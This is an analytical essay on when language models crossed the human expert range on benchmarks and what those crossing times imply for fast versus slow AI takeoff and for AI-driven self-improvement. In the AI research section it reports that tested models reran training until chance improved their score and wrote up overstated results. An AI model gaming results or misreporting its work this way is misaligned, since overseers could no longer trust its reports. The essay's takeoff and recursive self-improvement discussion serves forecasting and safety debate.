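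### How close ordinary models already were

By October 2024, models without reasoning training were close to some of the expert baselines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.5 points short on MMLU, so a slightly better base model could have passed that baseline without such training. On GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4.7 points below OpenAI's experts.

We can estimate when ordinary models would have passed the experts on GPQA Diamond if they had kept improving at their earlier pace of about 1.3 log-odds units a year. The table starts from the two available scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the published 65% and the 55% that Epoch AI measured.

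| Expert score | Actual crossing, by announcement | Projected from 65% | Projected from 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7% | September 2024 | January 2025 | June 2025 |
| 81.2% | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |

On these assumptions, reasoning training brought the crossings forward by about four to twelve months. Ordinary models would still have passed both groups of experts within about three years of GPT-4's release. The estimate is rough because ordinary models might not have kept improving at their earlier pace.

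Better base models explain the programming results much less well. In DeepSeek's test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked at about the 24th and 20th percentiles of human contestants. Quan and colleagues found a similar pattern in contests held between May and November 2024. Of the models they tested, only o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked above the bottom quarter of contestants. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, where they work, reached about the 60th percentile with only 32 billion parameters, while much larger open models without reasoning training stayed below the 20th.

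Models also passed experts on some tests before reasoning models existed. By the end of 2023, GPT-4 had passed the bar exam and matched the usual expert score on medical licensing questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from private tests, in which models beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in the middle of that year. They did not beat experts at troubleshooting from images until mid-2025, well after the first reasoning models. Expert crossings were therefore spread over several years, and the late-2024 cluster stands out partly because it involved the best-known tests in mathematics, science and programming.

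### How the choice of tests could create a cluster

If researchers had written several tests of similar difficulty at about the same time, models might pass them together even if progress was steady. The tests in the table don't fit this explanation well, because MMLU dates from 2020, MATH from 2021 and GPQA from 2023, while Codeforces has run contests since 2010.

Selection could still have created some of the clustering, because developers stop emphasising tests that their models have mastered. When OpenAI announced o1, it said that leading models did so well on MATH and an easier set of mathematics problems that these tests no longer distinguished one model from another, so it used the AIME instead. Tests still in use tend to be just beyond the reach of current models, so one large improvement will carry a model past several baselines at once. This helps explain why the crossings coincided,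 but not why o1 was so much better than GPT-4o.

### Training on tasks that computers can check

Reasoning training works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most mathematics and programming problems. The crossings of late 2024 were mainly on tests of this kind. If reasoning training helps only with such tests, it could explain the crossings without making models much better at other work.

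Several results support this. In a blind comparison by OpenAI, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photo was taken. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the checks took too long, and R1 solved 49.2% of problems on one software-engineering benchmark, compared with 42.0% for V3.

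The gain from reasoning also depends on the type of problem, even when a computer can check the answer. Zheng and colleagues compared R1 with V3 on contest problems that a computer can grade. R1's advantage was nearly 1,400 rating points in combinatorics and about 700 on problems that use segment trees. In game theory, where success often depends on a single insight, R1's advantage was among its smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it reasoned at length.

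Scores also rose on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Brodeur and colleagues used five cases that required decisions about managing a patient's care, and physicians graded the answers. The median score was 86% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources. Five cases are too few to show how far the benefits extend. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

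### Leaked questions and measurement errors

GPQA, MATH and MMLU were public long before September 2024, so some of their questions may have entered the models' training data. Guo and colleagues removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question, including about six million mathematics texts. They acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrased questions.

Leaks during pre-training cannot explain the gap between V3 and R1, because the two models share their pre-training. The gap was also large on China's 2024 high-school mathematics olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended. R1 solved 78.8% of the problems and V3 solved 43.2%. The rating gap on Zheng and colleagues' newly released contest problems was almost the same as in DeepSeek's own test. In the medical study, o1-preview diagnosed 79.8% of cases published before its training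 data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaks may have raised some scores, but they are a poor explanation for the cluster of crossings in late 2024.

A measurement error could make progress look faster on several indexes at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index both assume that every test or question follows the same kind of S-curve. If newer tests don't fit that curve, or focus more on reasoning, the index may accelerate when models reach them even if progress is steady. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its straight line fits both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

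This is a reasonable objection to the claim that overall AI progress became two to three times faster. It does little to explain the crossings, which compare models with people on one test at a time. It also doesn't affect the comparison between V3 and R1, since both took the same tests.

### How much each cause can explain

Reasoning training, including the longer thinking it makes possible, probably accounts for most of the cluster, but its share differs between tests:

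- **Programming:** nearly all of the crossing into the expert range. Ordinary models were far below the median contestant, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was close to the gain between models with the same base.
- **Graduate science questions:** the timing more than the crossing itself. Ordinary models would probably have passed the experts 4 to 12 months later.
- **MATH:** probably most of the gain, although V3's score suggests that ordinary models could have reached 90% soon afterwards, at least with help from reasoning models' output.
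- **MMLU:** at most the last few points.

The December crossings are harder to explain than those in September. OpenAI's o3 was rated 1,051 points higher than o1 on Codeforces, though both are reasoning models. Epoch AI considers it quite possible that OpenAI built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, some of the gain came from a better base model, and the public scores do not show how much.

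A better experiment would take an older base model and a newer one, and give reasoning training to one copy of each. A second copy of each would get the same amount of extra training, but not in reasoning. All four models would then answer newly written questions under several limits on thinking time, and experts would answer the same questions. Some of the questions would have to be ones that a computer can't grade. If reasoning training helped both base models equally, it would be largely a separate cause of the crossings. If it helped the newer one much more, the crossings required both reasoning training and a newer base model.

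DeepSeek may already have part of the answer, and could publish scores for the early version of R1 built on V2.5 next to those for V2.5 itself. For a full answer, it would also need a version of V3 that had not learned from R1.

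## What the crossing times imply for fast and slow takeoff

Machines took about half a century to go from beginner level at chess to beating the best humans, but language models have crossed the human range on many tests in about two years. The table lists the main crossing times and the biggest weakness of each estimate.

| Test | Lower baseline | Upper baseline | Crossing time | Main weakness |
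|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Highest human rating | About 49 years | Untraceable data for the start date |
| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | Over 30 years | Unknown start date |
| StarCraft | Recent learner | Strong professional | About 20 years | Two different games |
| Image classification | Untrained people | Trained annotator | 3 years | Baselines from six people |
| MMLU | Crowd workers | Estimate for experts | At least 39 months (30 to 48) | Expert score partly guesswork |
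| MATH | PhD student | Olympiad medallist | 27 months (4 to 30) | One person per baseline |
| GPQA | Non-specialists | Specialists | 18 to 24 months | Lower baseline close to random guessing |
| Medical questions | Pass mark | Usual expert score | 11 months | Elaborate prompting at the end |
| CFA exams | Level I pass | Level III pass | 17 to 21 months | No scores for leading analysts |
| Codeforces | Median contestant | Top 200 | 3 to 7 months | Many attempts per problem |
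| Programming contests | Median on Codeforces | Best at AtCoder | About 22 months | Two different contest sites |
| Informatics olympiad | Middle contestant | Best contestant | About 2 years | Far more computing power than students had |
| Forecasting | General public | Superforecasters | About 9 months or more | Some forecasters could copy market prices |

The nine crossings by language models took a median of about 21 months, using each crossing's main figure or the midpoint of its range. Like AI Impacts' list of games, the table leaves out unfinished crossings, such as housework, so it understates how long crossings take overall.

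### How well each view fits

Before 2023, someone might have expected AI to cross the human range in weeks, in one to three years, or over decades, as it did in board games.

The observed crossing times would be very unlikely if models really crossed the human range in weeks. If a crossing took four weeks and developers released a new leading model every three months, the chance of a release landing inside the human range would be about 31%, and two successive releases couldn't both land there. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released a year apart, both scored between the non-specialists and the specialists. At least four more models did the same before one passed the original experts. Only the crossing from the median to the top 200 on Codeforces could have taken weeks, and models still needed more than a year after that to beat the best programmers.

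A crossing time of decades also fits the data poorly. Thirty years would be about 17 times the median for language models. The choice of tests explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since nobody designed Codeforces contests with language models in mind.

A crossing time of one to three years fits the nine results best. But the same few models produced most of those results, so they are far from independent and provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. This view is also easy to favour after seeing the results.

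These crossing times are for test scores, so someone could accept that models took two years to cross the human range on exams and still expect a takeoff lasting weeks once AI can do AI research. Much of the disagreement in 2025 was about whether that position is reasonable or just a way to avoid admitting a mistake.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user of X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", partly out of youthful idealism. But he said that the crossing took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the question.

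Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, or about 270 weeks. Yudkowsky did not say which years he meant. If the crossing began with GPT-4o in May 2024, only about a year had passed when he wrote, which is under 2% of 75 years, and the full five and a quarter years would end in August 2029. The 7% therefore makes more sense as a generous upper limit than as a measurement.

The share would be far larger if it were measured by training computation instead of calendar time. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the latest five and a quarter years account for more than 99.9% of all the computation ever used in them.

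Critics replied that Yudkowsky's earlier predictions had been about much shorter periods. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he defined a fast increase as one on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A commenter who had worked at Yudkowsky's research institute similarly remembered the claim that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The researcher Steven Byrnes gives a similar account of the old scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, adding that it involved a small team with very little computing power. He still believes something close to it, though he says most AI safety researchers now consider it extremely unlikely or already disproved.

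Yudkowsky's view may have been less specific than this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it as a process lasting from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. The crossing times, at least for exams, are compatible with a few years but not with a few hours.

Other readers defended the chart by pointing out that the 2008 post was about how much room there is above human intelligence, which no exam result can refute. That is a fair reading of the post, but Yudkowsky confirmed that he was conceding a mistake about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like an Einstein.

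Some commenters argued that takeoff in Christiano's economic sense had not started, because AI had not discernibly affected world output. Takeoff could therefore still be fast by his test, even if exam scores rose gradually beforehand. Yudkowsky had made the related point in an earlier discussion that steady technical progress can have little practical effect until it passes a threshold. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaFold program for predicting protein structures was a forerunner of the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods.

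Another defence is that current models are not yet as intelligent as the village idiot in the relevant sense, so the crossing hasn't begun. This makes the chart hard to test unless its defenders say in advance what counts as the bottom of the range. One reader did so in 2023, treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as above the village idiot. The two models came out four years apart, so a much shorter second stage, from village idiot to Einstein, would have produced an Einstein-level AI within about a year of GPT-4. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis 44 months after GPT-4, which is nearly as long as the first stage. If the village idiot is GPT-4o, as Yudkowsky suggested, the first stage took a little over five years and the second about two and a half. That would somewhat support the chart, but only if a mathematical proof counts as reaching Einstein's level in general.

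### Have crossings become shorter?

The simplest argument for a fast takeoff is that crossing times have fallen from decades to a year or two. If they keep falling, AI might go from expert level to far beyond it in months or weeks.

Crossing times fell from decades to years, but the earlier and later figures come from different tasks and methods. Developers built a separate program for each game and depended heavily on slow improvements in hardware. A language model can improve at law, medicine and programming at the same time, so companies have a much stronger reason to invest in it. The shorter times are good evidence that general systems with large budgets improve faster than game programs did, but they give no reason to expect crossing times to keep shrinking by the same factor.

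Crossing times also appear to fall among language models, from 39 months on MMLU to 27 on MATH and 18 on GPQA. Most of this drop seems to come from the choice of baselines, because the gap between the human scores narrows in the same order. In log-odds corrected for guessing, the gap is about 3.8 units on MMLU, 2.6 on MATH and 2.1 on the full GPQA set. Models therefore crossed about 1.2 units a year on the first two tests and 1.4 on the third, though the comparison is rough.

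Indexes that combine many tests provide better evidence of acceleration, because progress on them sped up in 2024. Even so, cutting the median crossing time from 21 months to one month would require progress about 20 times as fast. We can't tell from past crossings whether that will happen, because people did most of the research behind them.

### Crossings measured in computation

The strongest argument for a slow takeoff is that crossing the human range took enormous growth in inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these gains amount to growth of about 13.5-fold a year in effective compute, the computation a developer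 would have needed to reach the same performance without new algorithms.

The table converts crossing times into computation using these rates.

| Crossing | Time | Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, shortest | 18 months | 10-fold | 50-fold |
| Programming, median to best | 22 months | 16-fold | 120-fold |
| GPQA, longest | 24 months | 20-fold | 180-fold |
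| MATH | 27 months | 30-fold | 350-fold |
| MMLU | 39 months | 130-fold | 4,700-fold |

For comparison, GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text. On a logarithmic scale, the 180-fold increase for GPQA is about two-fifths of the distance between those models. That makes it hard to argue that the step from an educated non-specialist to a specialist is tiny.

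These figures describe the industry's average growth, not the models that began and ended each crossing. The growth rate is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024, so training compute could have grown between 2-fold and 140-fold over 24 months. The table also excludes improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting and reasoning. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another threefold a year, which would raise the 180-fold figure to about 1,600-fold.

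Without growth in training compute, the crossings would have taken much longer. If only algorithms had improved, at threefold a year, a 180-fold increase would have taken 4.7 years instead of two. It might have taken even longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

This is good evidence against a takeoff driven by hardware, because a company can't build 20 times as much computing capacity in a month. But it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff driven by algorithms, since AI systems might find improvements much faster than people do. Whether they can depends partly on how language models got their abilities.

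### Learning from human data

Crossing times may be weak evidence about takeoff because language models learned from human-written text. Pre-training can bring a model from random output to something like human ability in a single run lasting weeks or months. One commenter in the 2025 discussion argued that further progress is slower because developers can collect text from the internet to imitate ordinary people, but much less text shows how the best experts think. On this account, models stayed in the human range because human examples brought them there, and the delay is not evidence of how far apart people are in intelligence.

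Yudkowsky seems to hold a similar view. In an interview after GPT-4 came out, he said AI was spending longer near the human level than he had imagined. He thought he had found it easier to picture AI with all the important abilities than AI with only some of them.

A second commenter suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, and that one sign of this is how many examples they need to learn. A person's chess rating will rise more after 1,000 games than a program's will. Others replied that developers have never tried very hard to make game programs learn from few examples, because a program can play millions of games against itself almost for free. These programs also use much smaller networks than language models do, and smaller networks learn less from each example. The chess comparison therefore doesn't show that AI can't learn efficiently.

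If models could only imitate people, their progress should have slowed as they approached expert level. Progress on GPQA sped up instead. A third commenter made the same objection using METR's time horizon, which grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it. The commenter thinks performance has risen roughly with the logarithm of computation all along.

But the imitation account can be adjusted to fit these results. In 2023, another reader explained that chess and Go programs could teach themselves because the rules of the game determine who won, whereas GPT had no such rules for telling a good essay from nonsense. Reasoning training later gave language models a similar way to check their answers in mathematics and programming. On this version of the account, models should go well beyond people where computers can check the work, and improve more slowly where success depends on judgement.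 Results from 2025 and 2026 can test both predictions.

### Mathematics beyond expert level

In mathematics, progress continued past expert level. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the tier's 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. For a revised version of the tier, Vellum, an AI software company, lists later scores of 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

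The rise from 5% to 97.6% is about 6.7 units of log-odds in 14 months, or 5.7 a year. The fastest stretch of progress on GPQA was about 3.6 units a year. The comparison is rough, because the tests have different slopes and revising the questions may have raised the later scores, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* finds no sign of one for that model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

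Models then helped solve problems that no person had solved. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

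Scott Alexander illustrated a very fast takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. The actual advance in mathematics took more than three and a half years, even counting from GPT-4, which was already far smarter than a cow, and at the end a mathematician continued to choose the direction of the work. That was still much faster than progress in chess, even though chess programs had from the start an exact rule for what counts as a win.

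### AI research

AI research matters more for takeoff than mathematics does, and models have been weaker at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, an AI model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

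GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its result, so coming up with ideas is not the only difficulty.

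The test covers just one discovery, and most human researchers would also fail to match a chosen paper on demand. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The AI company Prime Intellect saw a similar outcome in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best models closed part of that gap, but none found a fundamentally new method.

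Models do much better when the research already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could use the original code and data to reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one benchmark, and that fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of models on tasks that depend more on judgement. The models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff judged none of those tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the adjusted imitation account well but don't prove it, because tasks that need judgement also tend to be longer and less familiar, and either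 difference could explain the models' difficulties.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI can accelerate research without having original ideas, for example by writing code and running experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this was happening at one leading company. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

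If progress is twice as fast, a crossing that used to take two years would take one. The range of speedup estimates gives 8 to 18 months, which is faster than we would expect from past crossings alone, but still longer than a matter of weeks.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone would support a less dramatic conclusion, with one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace. He still finds METR's conclusion unsurprising and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

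Researchers disagree about how far such a speed-up could go. In his *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson lists three possible bottlenecks, none of which he considers decisive: new algorithms may become harder to find, developers may have to retrain each model from scratch, and experiments need a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that fully automated research might produce dramatically better systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power, because better algorithms would also let experiments and training runs use less of it.

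The growth rates above give a rough idea of what a very fast crossing would require. Let *s* be how many times faster algorithms improve than they do now. The time in years for a 180-fold increase in effective compute is then about

ln 180 / (ln 4.5 + *s* × ln 3).

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Time for a 180-fold increase |
|---|---|
| Current rate | 2 years |
| 2 times | 17 months |
| 10 times | 5 months |
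| 55 times | 1 month |

The formula assumes that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate and that improvements don't get harder to find. The growth in compute hardly matters when the speed-up is large. Even with no growth in compute, a tenfold speed-up would bring the time down to under six months.

A 55-fold speed-up in research would require automating nearly all of it. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work instantly, people do the rest at their usual pace, and the two can't overlap. Research then becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, but a 55-fold speed-up requires automating about 98%. If choosing experiments and interpreting results takes up even a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't do it, research could become at most ten times as fast.

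This is why the models' weakness at judgement matters so much for takeoff. Hanson made a related argument in 2008, using the example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team built tools partly to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

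Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a system's output feeds back into improving the system. That loop was slow for Engelbart, whose tools depended on people to think of the improvements. It is faster for companies whose models write code for their successors, and these companies can run many copies of a model at once to look for small insights. People still have to decide which ones are worth pursuing, and the crossing times contain almost no information about how long that will be the case.
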